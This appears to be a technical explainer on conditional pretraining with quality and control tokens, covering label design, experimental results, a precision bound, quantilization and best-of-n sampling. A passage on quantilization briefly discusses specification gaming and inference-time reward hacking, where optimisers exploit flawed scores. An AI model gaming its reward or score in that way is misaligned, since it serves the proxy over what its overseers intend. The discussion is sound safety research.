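# Conditional pretraining with quality and control tokens: how far it can make excellent outputs typical

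## What quality and control tokens are

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on labeled text. Before training, the developers attach a short marker to each passage, such as its source ("Wikipedia") or a grade for its quality ("high"). The model learns which kinds of text follow which markers. A user who wants good text can then put the marker for good text before the request, and the model continues from there. The hope is that a model that only occasionally produces excellent work will produce it routinely when asked in the right way.

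### Why a good answer can be possible and still rare

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. To write, the model draws a next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the notation of *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), the model learns p(x), the probability of a whole passage x, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

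This procedure does not favour good text over bad. The model makes the smallest prediction error when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose a thousand web pages answer the same cooking question, and ten of the answers are excellent, seven hundred are passable and the rest are wrong. A model that had learned this material perfectly would give an excellent answer about one time in a hundred. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as imitation of internet text, including its falsehoods, insults, private data and buggy code.

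A language model learns a distribution, meaning a spread of possible continuations with a probability for each, rather than blending the answers it has seen into a single middling one. Any one sample can come from anywhere in that spread, including the top. People sometimes call a model "the average of the internet", which Lin (2026) lists as a misconception in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Lin treats the blandness of familiar chatbots as a product choice that different prompts and sampling settings can change. Calling the model an average is still right about proportions, because over many samples, a model fresh from pretraining produces roughly the mix of good and bad text it was trained on.

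The *base distribution* is the distribution of outputs a model gives when nobody asks for a label. Its *tail* consists of the outputs that are rare under it, and here we care about the unusually good ones. Whether they are too rare to be useful depends on how many attempts the user can make. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then at least one of N samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, a formula that *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) applies to models trained on problems with checkable solutions. With p at one in a hundred, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred attempts contain a success 63% of the time, and five hundred attempts almost always do. The model can produce the answer, but a user who reads only the first attempt will rarely see it, and a user who generates five hundred needs a way to recognise the good one. That is easy for a computer program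 with tests but not for an essay.

Sometimes the most probable answer is already a good one. In Keskar and colleagues' example, a well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability and Sydney, Melbourne and other cities smaller ones. Lowering the "temperature", a sampling setting that concentrates the draws on the most probable tokens, is enough in this case because the most probable answer is correct. When the most probable answer is mediocre, a lower temperature makes the model more likely to give it.

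### Labels and labellers

A *control token* is a token or short text that comes before a passage in training and gives a property of that passage, such as its source. A *quality label* is a control token whose value grades the passage. The *labeller* is whoever or whatever assigns the grade: a person, a classifier, an ordinary program or another language model. Consider two invented web passages on the same point:

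> Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air presses on it less.
>
> water boils faster up high because its closer to the sun

With quality labels, the training text becomes:

> Quality: high. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air presses on it less.
>
> Quality: low. water boils faster up high because its closer to the sun

In *conditional training*, the passages stay the same and the model still predicts the next token, but the preceding tokens now include a label. The result is a model of p(x | c), the distribution of text x given label c. *Conditioning* happens after training, when the user supplies "Quality: high", adds a question if needed, and samples. The output then comes from the distribution the model has learned for highly graded text, to the extent it has learned one, rather than from the whole mix of training text.

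"Quality" here means quality according to a particular labeller, and labellers differ a good deal. Korbak and colleagues used a different one for each of their three tasks: a classifier for offensive language, a detector of personal information, and a program that checks Python code against a style guide. They gave a "good" token to each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token to the rest. In the Python task, code could therefore be labelled "good" for its neat formatting even if it didn't run.

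*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses broader criteria to label documents. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores each document's writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. The scores yield an overall grade from one to five, which becomes one of five labels from "low" to "high".

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested labels that took more steps to produce. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, another finished language model, first graded 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value. A simple statistical model then learned to reproduce those grades and scored the rest of the collection, which kept only text whose score rounded to 3 or more. The coarser version of the label therefore has only three grades, and the lowest is a 3, which would be a respectable grade on the open web.

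### From naming the source to grading the text

Control tokens were first used to choose a kind of text rather than its quality, and translation was an early use. *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes adding a tag for the subject field to the end of each sentence, so that "Headache may be experienced", tagged as medical, is paired with a French sentence that uses the clinical word *céphalées*. Earlier work had controlled the politeness of translations in the same way. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) built a text generator that took the desired content and several style settings as inputs.

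CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, applied the idea to general text. It had 1.63 billion parameters, which was large for 2019, and Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 gigabytes of text from many places. Every training sequence began with a code for its domain, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews, news or an individual forum on the website Reddit. Given the opening words "A knife" and the code for horror stories, CTRL wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. Given the same words and the code for reviews, it wrote a satisfied customer's four-star review. These domain codes took almost no work to make, since the source of each text was already known and nobody had to judge the text.

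Users could follow CTRL's code for reviews with a star rating, and the model would then praise a product or complain about it. This early label was evaluative, but it rated the product rather than the writing. A five-star review can be well or badly written, so the star rating was not yet a quality label in the sense meant here.

Tags for machine-made training data came closer to marking quality. Translation systems often learn partly from sentence pairs that another program has translated, which are noisier than human translations. In 2019 Caswell and colleagues proposed marking these pairs with a special token so that the model could distinguish them from human translations. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extends the scheme with separate tags for three sources of secondary data. Such a tag still identifies where the data came from, but its purpose is to keep the flaws of one source from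 spreading to everything the model writes.

Korbak and colleagues put the judgement itself into the label, and did so during pretraining. Earlier efforts to fit models to human preferences had mostly come after pretraining. In the same year, Rallio (2023) used the name "conditional pretraining" in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-data organisation LAION, and compared the labels to film ratings and spoiler warnings. The comparison fits in one respect, since a film rating leaves the film unchanged and lets the viewer choose.

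Later designs vary what the labels cover and where they go. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) labels only unsafe text. It inserts a warning token at random points inside passages that a safety scorer has flagged, and during generation a search procedure steers away from continuations likely to produce that token. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) returned to labeling by source, putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the good/bad pair with 844 features of meaning and fed them to the model through a channel separate from the text.

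### Prompting, filtering and reinforcement learning

A user can also ask an ordinary, unlabelled model for good work, for instance by opening with "The following answer is by a leading expert". An equation from Castillo and colleagues brings out the difference. Suppose the training data mix two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An unlabelled model has to infer from the context which source it is continuing, so its prediction is a weighted sum over the sources:

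p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

The first factor is the probability of the next word if the text comes from a given source. The second is the probability that the text does come from that source, given the words so far, so whoever writes those words controls it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model predict Reddit-like text. A model that receives the source as an input uses only the first factor, because it doesn't have to infer the source.

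The same reasoning applies to "excellent" and "mediocre" as to the two websites. A flattering prompt makes excellent text more likely only to the extent that flattering introductions preceded excellent text in the training data, and many web pages that promise expert advice contain none. A quality label predicts what follows more reliably, because a labeller assigned it after scoring the passage. Gao and colleagues found a similar difference when they put suitable web addresses, some of them invented, before test questions. This improved the scores of a model trained with addresses but hardly changed those of a standard model.

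The boundary is not sharp, however, because ordinary training text contains many natural labels, such as bylines, journal names and web addresses, and an unlabelled model learns something from all of them. The first factor in the equation also still depends on the words so far when a label is present, so a clumsy opening can make what follows worse even under the best label.

*Filtering* uses the same kind of labeller, but developers remove the low-scoring passages before training instead of marking them. This shifts the base distribution towards better text, so users don't have to ask for it. However, the model learns nothing from the removed text, and a badly written page may hold a fact or a turn of phrase that appears nowhere else. Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping undesirable text in the training data because good text is scarce and less varied data can make a model less robust.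 Conditional training keeps all the text and lets users choose which kind to generate when they sample. The two methods can also be combined, as in the educational web text that Fan and colleagues used, where labels graded the text that remained after filtering.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and an update to the parameters makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The effect can be much like what conditional training aims for. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on factual questions as moving correct answers from the low-probability tail towards the top of the model's distribution. Many of these are answers the model would already have reached before this training, given enough samples. Reinforcement learning can repeat the process with new attempts from the improved model, whereas conditional training on a fixed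 collection grades existing text once.

*Quark* (2022) puts conditional training inside a loop taken from reinforcement learning. The procedure samples text from a model, scores it, sorts it into bands by score and gives each band its own token. The model then trains on this labelled text in the ordinary way, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Next, it generates new samples under the token for the highest band, and these join the pool for another round.

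Without such a loop, the quality of a labelled model's outputs depends on the labels and the text they are attached to. A "high" label attached to a third of the collection cannot by itself single out the best page in a thousand, which limits how far asking for that label can make excellent outputs typical. For the model of Cui and colleagues, another language model did the selecting by grading the documents before training, and someone had already written the passages that earned the top grade.

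## How the tokens are trained and why they may help learning

Most of the work in conditional training is scoring the passages and making a few decisions about the label, such as how much text it covers and whether to leave some text unlabeled. These decisions affect how well the label steers the model and how well the model works without one.

### The recipe

Korbak and colleagues gave every segment of a document (a sentence or a line of code) a score R and labelled it "good" if R reached a threshold t, otherwise "bad". In the code task, R was minus the number of style violations per character and t was zero, so a single violation made a line "bad".

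Finer scores allow more labels, such as the five used by Cui and colleagues. In small, carefully selected collections, most documents get nearly the same grade, so for these the researchers ask the labelling model which of two documents would be more useful for training. They include each document in seven comparisons. They then use a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their wins and losses, to convert the results into a score for each document, and sort the scores into five bins.

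Training then proceeds as usual. For a document with segments x₁, x₂, … and labels c₁, c₂, …, the loss is

loss = − Σᵢ [ log p(cᵢ | everything before it) + log p(xᵢ | everything before it, including cᵢ) ]

The negative logarithm of a probability falls to zero as the probability rises to one, so training lowers the loss by making the actual text more probable. The term for xᵢ is the ordinary next-token loss, except that the model can also use the label to predict the text. The term for cᵢ trains the model to predict the label, and some developers leave it out. With one label per document, the loss is −log p(c) − log p(x | c).

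This loss, like the ordinary one, does not favour good text. It penalises a badly predicted word equally under either label, so the model learns to write both kinds. The user steers it towards good text only at sampling, by starting the text with "good". Korbak and colleagues' models had also learned to predict the labels, so they could have produced a "bad" token partway through and continued with bad text. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting that token's probability to zero. In the code task, they let the model write more "good" tokens at the start of new lines and deleted them afterwards.

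Documents need to be scored only once, but scoring can take a lot of compute. Cui and colleagues count six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training and two for each token that passes through the labeller. By that count, running a labeller as large as the model over the whole collection once adds a third to the compute for one pass of training. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 hours of processor time having a language model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, roughly what it took to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model. The web addresses they used in their main experiments came with the data and needed no labelling.

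### Design choices

Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each sentence or line worked much better than labeling each document. A likely reason is that when a long, polite web page contains one insult, a single label marks either hundreds of harmless sentences as bad or the insult as good. Expertise and educational value are harder to judge from one sentence, and Cui and colleagues grade whole documents for these qualities.

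The label can be a new token or ordinary words. A new token cannot be mistaken for part of the text, and developers can block it during sampling without blocking an ordinary word. But it starts without a meaning, which is a disadvantage if training is already under way. When Korbak and colleagues added their two tokens to finished models, they gave each one the average of the existing tokens' internal representations plus a little noise. The models still got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. Cui and colleagues write their labels as plain words such as "medium-high", which leaves the vocabulary unchanged. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) combines the two approaches by writing the label in ordinary text between new tokens that mark its start and end.

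A written critique can replace the single label. Cui and colleagues had their labeller write one or two sentences on each document, so that the model could connect the text with the reasons for its grade. The critiques did somewhat better than the short labels in their tests, but they make sampling more work, because someone has to supply a critique of a text that doesn't exist yet. To get such critiques, the researchers showed a language model some from the training data and asked it to write new ones describing excellent work.

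Developers disagree about whether to train on the label. Cui and colleagues do so in pretraining, to teach the model how feedback relates to the document. In later fine-tuning, they put the label in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, and exclude that message from the loss. Gao and colleagues exclude the label from the loss throughout, because training on it slightly lowered test scores in early trials.

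A model trained only on labelled text may do badly without a label. Gao and colleagues tested this with 1.6-billion-parameter models, using web addresses as the labels in training and leaving them out when testing on ten sets of questions. A model trained without addresses scored 55.7 on average, while one trained with an address before every document scored 50.3. Mixing in 10% of unlabelled text throughout training raised the second score to 56.4. Saving the unlabelled text for the last 10% of training, a phase they call the cooldown, raised it to 56.7.

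Fan and colleagues chose the even mixture because it lets developers use any intermediate version of the model without labels. Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of sentences unlabelled, which brought the model's predictions slightly closer to those of GPT-3, a much larger model, with almost no increase in unwanted text. Guidance also requires unlabelled text in training, because it compares the model's predictions with and without the label.

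### Better samples and better learning

A labelled model can beat an ordinary one through a *sampling effect* or a *learning effect*. In the sampling effect, the label selects one of several ways of answering that the model has learned. In the learning effect, the labels make the training text easier to learn from, so the model is better even without a label. Testing the same model with and without its label distinguishes the two effects.

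Gao and colleagues isolated the sampling effect by giving one model the same set of common-sense questions with different web addresses in front. The model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Its parameters were identical each time, so the address changed only which learned behaviours the model showed.

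The averages over ten tests show both effects. The model trained on addresses and given a cooldown scored 56.7 when tested without an address, compared with 55.7 for the ordinary model, so the learning effect was 1.0 point. Suitable addresses raised the address-trained model's score by another 0.5 points, which is the sampling effect.

By contrast, when Cui and colleagues used quality labels to continue training an existing model on mathematics and code, it performed about as well as a model trained without labels if they left the label out at test time. Nearly all of the gain in those runs therefore came from supplying the label.

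Labels can help learning only because real models have limited data, parameters and training time. The base distribution is a weighted sum of the labelled ones, p(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c), and a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn the same p(x) with or without labels. Gao and colleagues give the example of the businessman Tim Cook, who appears online both in biographies and in jokes like "Tim doesn't cook anymore". With a source label, the model doesn't have to infer which kind of page the text comes from, so more of its capacity and training can go towards learning what each kind contains.

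### Marking the useful text

The largest learning effect comes from an artificial experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, with random birth dates, universities and employers, and estimated how many bits of this information each model had stored. Models trained on each fact 100 times, with no other text, stored about one bit per parameter. When the training data also included seven junk tokens for each useful one, models stored about a twentieth as much, even though they were still trained on each fact 100 times.

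Putting a special token before the useful passages, but not before the junk, reduced the loss in knowledge storage capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token had no prior meaning, and the model had no instruction to remember the text after it. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can learn on their own which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritize those sources in their limited storage.

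Repetition also helped. Without the token, showing each fact 300 times amid the junk left the models a factor of 3 below the junk-free result, and showing it 600 times left them a factor of 1.5 below. The token therefore helped as much as repeating the useful text somewhere between three and six times as often, which is a large benefit when that text is scarce.

Junk may do less harm to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested models on ordinary web text mixed with documents of random or shuffled words, until as little as about 10% of the documents were intact. A model with 15 million parameters predicted text worse than one trained on the clean collection, whatever the amount of junk. In larger models the gap closed with enough training. These tests measured prediction error, not stored facts, so they don't directly contradict Allen-Zhu and Li. But they suggest that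 a large model can often recognise worthless text without a marker, at least when it is as obviously worthless as shuffled words.

Gao and colleagues looked for the same benefit in real web text. With web-domain labels and a cooldown, their 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 160 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, 33% fewer. Further filtering, which kept the top 70% of a pool by classifier score, gave an average of only 56.0, but the same classifier had already filtered this collection once. The labels also helped in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on two other web collections. Because of the cost, each result comes from a single training run.

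The meaning of the address did not matter. When the researchers replaced each site's domain with its own fixed random string, the average stayed at 56.7. Cutting the address down to its ending, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2. The model seems to benefit from information about which documents belong together, provided the groups are fine enough. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose, or may organise its representation of the collection better without learning which groups are good.

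One result fits awkwardly with both. Although the labelled model answered more questions correctly, it was no better at predicting unlabelled web text overall. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, against 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the one with more data.

### When labels do not help

Later experiments reproduced only part of this. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A model trained with full web addresses matched the ordinary one after 60 billion tokens. Labels for topic and format gave no benefit, nor did a three-grade quality label. Their version of Gao and colleagues' method, including the cooldown, scored exactly the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software may explain the discrepancy.

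In their follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues traced the failure of the quality label to its coarseness. Using the same labeller, they replaced the three rounded grades with two-digit scores from 25 to 50. They also tried placing the label after the text, for the model to predict. The averages over nine tests, all taken without a label, were as follows.

| What accompanied each training document | Average score |
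|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Three-grade quality label before the text | 46.6 |
| Two-digit quality label before the text | 47.3 |
| Full web address before the text | 47.7 |
| Five meaningless tokens before the text | 47.1 |
| Three-grade quality label after the text | 47.1 |
| Two-digit quality label after the text | 46.8 |

The two-digit label also let the model match ordinary training with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Scores rise slowly late in training, so the 0.6-point gain corresponds to a 40% reduction in data. Combining the label with the web address gave an early lead that disappeared by the end of training.

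The five meaningless tokens make the result harder to interpret, because they were the same for every document yet produced about two-thirds of the gain from the two-digit label. Fan and colleagues found that the model used these tokens differently in good and poor documents, which suggests that it had formed its own quality categories. If so, the labeller's grades added only a little to what the model could work out without them.

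When the label was placed after the text, the coarse label worked better than the fine one. The model learned to predict the two-digit scores very accurately, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this took capacity away from more useful skills. Its internal representations were slightly better for judging quality and worse for identifying the topic.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a case where labels do serious harm. They generated training sequences from 32 possible artificial grammars, each defined by choosing between two alternatives at each of five levels of rules. The labels revealed the choices at none, one, three or all five levels, and half of the training sequences had no label. At test time, the model received the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and had to complete it grammatically.

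With the first five tokens as a prompt, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. The model trained with three levels of labels succeeded 7% of the time, and the one with all five levels never did. With 25 tokens, which were enough to identify the grammar, the three models succeeded 82%, 88% and 83% of the time. The labelled models had relied on the label to identify the grammar and had not learned to infer it from a few tokens.

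The real-text experiments show a milder version of this pattern. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points with five worked examples in the prompt, but by only 0.2 with none. Without examples, the three-grade quality label lowered the average by 0.9 points.

A user who supplies the label avoids much of this problem. Higuchi and colleagues' labelled models predicted text much better when given the label at test time. The label's effect on sampling can still be small. When Fan and colleagues put the top quality score in front of the questions with five worked examples, their three-grade model rose from 46.6 to 47.0, just above the 46.7 of ordinary training. These tests measured knowledge and common sense, so they are weak evidence of how much the label improved the writing.

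### A theorem about exact labels

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) studies how much quality labels can speed up learning in theory. The task is to estimate an unknown parameter, such as the mean of a bell curve, from n random samples. The error normally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as much data reduces it to a tenth. The paper proves that with exact good/bad labels, the error can shrink in proportion to n^(−1), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the same increase in data reduces it to about a hundredth.

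Suppose we draw n samples from a bell curve whose width we know but whose mean θ we don't, and we label a sample good exactly when it lies within a distance r of θ. If a sample at x is good, θ lies between x − r and x + r, and if it is bad, θ lies outside that range. The values of θ that agree with every label form a short interval around the true mean, whose length depends on the samples nearest to the boundary between good and bad. The expected number of samples within a distance w of the boundary is proportional to n × w, so the nearest sample is typically about 1/n away. An estimate taken from this interval therefore has an error of order 1/n, while the plain average of the samples, which ignores the labels, has an error of order n^(−1/2).

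The general proof has two steps. By a standard result in learning theory, any parameter that agrees with all n labels will mislabel at most a fraction of order (log n)/n of new samples. Jourdan and Flammarion then assume that moving θ by a small distance s changes the label on at least a share α × s of the samples. A parameter that mislabels very few samples must therefore lie close to the true value θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

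‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ C × [ d log(n/d) + log(1/δ) ] / (α n)

where C is a constant and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated the labelling rules can be. They also prove that no method can improve on the order 1/n in general.

The faster rate depends on using the labels as hard constraints, so that a single contradicting label rules out a value of θ. Minimising a smooth loss, which only penalises disagreement, generally gives a rate of n^(−1/2) even when every label is correct, and can converge to the wrong value.

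The effect of label noise depends on its form. If the chance of a "good" label rises gradually with the underlying score, there is no sharp boundary to exploit and the rate returns to n^(−1/2). Occasional random mistakes also make the hard constraints fail. If a labeller flips 1% of labels at random, the true parameter has only a 0.004% chance of agreeing with all of 1,000 labels. But the share of "good" labels still jumps at the boundary in that case, and Jourdan and Flammarion expect that a method that tolerates some contradictions could keep the 1/n rate, though they have not proved it.

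Language models are far from meeting these assumptions. Conditional training minimises a smooth loss and never rejects a set of parameters because of one contradiction, so it resembles the slow estimators in the paper more than the fast one. The theorem also requires labels that depend, in a known way, on the same θ that generates the samples, which makes each label direct evidence about θ. Style checkers and people grading essays apply outside standards, so their labels are much weaker evidence of how often each sentence occurs on the web.

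In the paper's main examples, a sample counts as good when its likelihood exceeds a threshold, but excellent writing is usually improbable under the base distribution. The bound also grows with the complexity of the model, and the experiments used simple distributions with at most 10,000 samples. If the labels led to a faster rate, the data saving would keep growing as training got longer. The savings of 33% and 40% from source and quality labels were each measured against a single baseline length, so they can't show whether the rate changed or the labels only saved a fixed amount of data.

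## How much conditioning can raise the probability of an excellent output

The sampling effect has an upper limit. If a model has learned its labelled training data perfectly and a user supplies the top label, the chance of an excellent output equals the share of training documents with that label that are excellent. This share is the label's *precision*.

Bayes' rule shows what precision depends on. Write E for "the document is excellent" and L for "the document has the top label":

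P(E | L) = P(L | E) × P(E) / P(L)

Here P(E) is the chance of excellence under the base distribution, P(L) is the share of documents with the label, which we can call q, and P(L | E) is the share of excellent documents that received it. Dividing by P(E) gives the gain from conditioning:

P(E | L) / P(E) = P(L | E) / q ≤ 1/q

If a fraction q of documents has a label, conditioning on that label can multiply the chance of excellence by at most 1/q, and the gain reaches that limit only if every excellent document has the label. Even with a perfect labeller, a label on half of the documents can at most double the chance, and a label on the top 1% can multiply it by at most 100.

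### A worked example

Suppose one document in 10,000 is excellent, and a labeller marks the top 1% of documents, including 90% of the excellent ones. The chance that a labelled document is excellent is then 0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.01, or 0.9%. This is 90 times the base rate, but more than 99 in 100 outputs would still not be excellent.

The labeller in this example accepts nine in ten excellent documents and fewer than one in a hundred of the others. But the others are so numerous that the ones it wrongly accepts outnumber the excellent documents by 110 to 1.

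If the labeller still finds 90% of the excellent documents, q has to fall to 0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.018% of the data, for half of the outputs to be excellent. To achieve this, the labeller can wrongly accept only about one in 11,000 ordinary documents.

These figures assume that the user supplies only the label. A request changes the base rate, because some kinds of document are excellent more often than others. For example, if one in 100 documents that open like the request is excellent, and the labeller is as accurate on these documents as on the rest, the original top-1% label gives a 48% chance of an excellent output.

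### Rare labels and scarce examples

A label has to be rare to be precise enough, but the model also needs examples to learn what it means. Korbak and colleagues' training collections each held 3.32 billion tokens, so a label applied to 0.018% of one would cover about 600,000 tokens. In their web text, which had 1.95 million documents, that would be about 350 documents, roughly half of them excellent. The model would have to learn from these what excellence looks like in every subject and format, and how it differs from whatever misled the labeller in the other half.

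A label that rare may also take a long time to learn. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), language models learned rare tokens substantially later in training than frequent ones. This evidence is indirect because the paper measures when a model learns to predict a token, not when it learns to use that token to predict the text that follows. Writing the label in ordinary words would avoid a rare token, but the training data would still contain few examples linking those words to excellent text.

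Developers could show the model the labelled documents more often. Ideally, this leaves the label's precision unchanged, because the excellent documents and the mislabelled ones become more frequent in the same proportion. With only 350 documents, however, a model may memorise them and reproduce passages when prompted with the label. Another option is to use finer grades, if the model can apply what it learns from the top 1% to the top 0.1% and beyond.

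The shortage eases as the collection grows. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, 0.018% is 1.8 billion tokens, or about a million documents of the same average length. That is more than half as much text as Korbak and colleagues used to train an entire model. But if only one document in ten million in this larger collection were excellent, the label would again cover fewer than two million tokens.

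### Conditioning as quantilization

When the top label marks every document above a threshold score, exact conditioning removes the documents below the threshold and multiplies the probability of every other document by 1/q:

p(x | L) = p(x) / q if x scores above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

This makes the model a *quantilizer* for the labeller's score. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea as choosing at random from the top few percent of some trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would ordinarily do. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, points out that a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build one. A commenter there notes that this becomes trivial if the training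 data include rewards, since the user can ask for a reward in the top 5%.

We can measure how hard a quantilizer selects by its KL divergence from the base distribution, which is the average, over the outputs it produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. Every output it produces is exactly 1/q times likelier, so the selection pressure is ln(1/q). This is 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the top-1% label and 8.6 nats for the 0.018% label.

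Selection pressure depends only on how rare the label is, so a label for the longest 1% of documents exerts 4.6 nats of pressure, the same as a label for the best 1%. How much of that pressure favours excellent documents depends on what the labeller's score measures.

Removing bad text takes much less selection pressure than finding excellent text. If 1% of documents are offensive and a labeller marks all the others "good", conditioning on "good" eliminates the offensive text with only 0.01 nats of selection pressure, but raises the chance of an excellent document by at most 1%.

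Taylor's main result limits the harm from a flawed score. Let cost(x) be any harm that the score overlooks, with a value of zero or more for every output. No output becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so

expected cost when conditioning ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose that one base output in a million contains a dangerous error that the labeller cannot detect. Under the top-1% label, the rate of such errors is at most one in 10,000, and under the 0.018% label it is at most one in 180. The rate reaches these limits only if the labeller gives every dangerous output a top score.

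Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee of this kind, and *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a method raises some output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, all of the hidden cost could lie in that output, and the bound would fail. Among methods that stay within this factor, choosing from the top q gives the highest average score.

The guarantee assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that outputs may be worse than their scores suggest but not better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without this assumption. If outputs can be much better than their scores suggest but only slightly worse, the best guarantee comes from either purely imitating the base distribution or maximising the score outright. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has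 any guarantee.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated control tasks, by imitating only the highest-scoring demonstrations. With perfect learning, this filtering would give the same distribution as conditioning on a label. In one task, controlling a hopping robot, the score was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true aim was to stay up and move forward. Imitating the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations worked substantially better than imitating all of them. In the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball, filtering did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations. In all three tasks, filtering achieved more of the true aim than a system trained to maximise the score.

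The pinball result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because pinball was the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Carey says that results can depart from the guarantee in practice because the learner sees a sample of demonstrations instead of the full distribution, and because it imitates them imperfectly. The pinball data had only 380 recorded games, so the top 1% would be three or four games.

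### Best-of-n sampling

A user with a scorer can also use *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n outputs and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the winner's position as n × u^(n−1), where u is an output's position in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

Choosing the best of n samples makes the very best outputs almost n times more likely, while lower-ranked outputs gain less or become less likely. The best of 100 samples comes from the top 1% only 63% of the time, whereas conditioning on an exact top-1% label always gives an output from that range. But best-of-100 sampling favours the better outputs within the top 1%, while the label raises the probability of all of them by the same factor.

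Researchers have long given the selection pressure of best-of-n as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, choosing the better one every time takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice, as with long documents.

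The table applies both methods to the worked example. The best-of-n rows assume a judge that always ranks an excellent document above the rest.

| Method | Chance of an excellent document | Selection pressure (nats) | Documents written per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |
| Label on 1% of documents | 0.9% | 4.6 | 1 |
| Best of 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 100 |
| Best of 272 | 2.7% | 4.6 | 272 |
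| Label on 0.018% of documents | 50% | 8.6 | 1 |
| Best of 6,931 | 50% | 7.8 | 6,931 |
| Label on 1%, then best of 77 | 50% | 8.0 | 77 |

At equal selection pressure, best-of-n does better than a threshold. Beirami and colleagues reached the same conclusion by measuring how often a selected output beats a fresh one from the base model. They compared best-of-n with sampling until an output passes a threshold, which produces the same distribution as an exact top-q label. Sampling to a threshold takes 1/q attempts on average, but it scores higher than best-of-n for the same average number of attempts. With an average of 100 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of beating a fresh output, against 99.0% for best-of-100.

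According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, quantilizers are probably not competitive, because even a small amount of selection takes many samples. A model trained with quality labels writes only one document per request, since the labeller has already sorted the training data. But developers have to choose the threshold before training, and the model has to learn the label well.

The last row of the table combines the two methods. The label raises the chance of excellence 90-fold, so the user needs 77 attempts instead of 6,931. A label too imprecise to make excellent outputs typical can therefore still greatly reduce the number of attempts, if someone or something can recognise the excellent document among the 77.

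### Preference training as conditioning

Preference training, the usual way of turning a pretrained model into an assistant, can have the same effect as conditioning. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution p. The aim is to find the distribution π that maximises

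average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the best solution would be to produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that with the penalty the solution is

π*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

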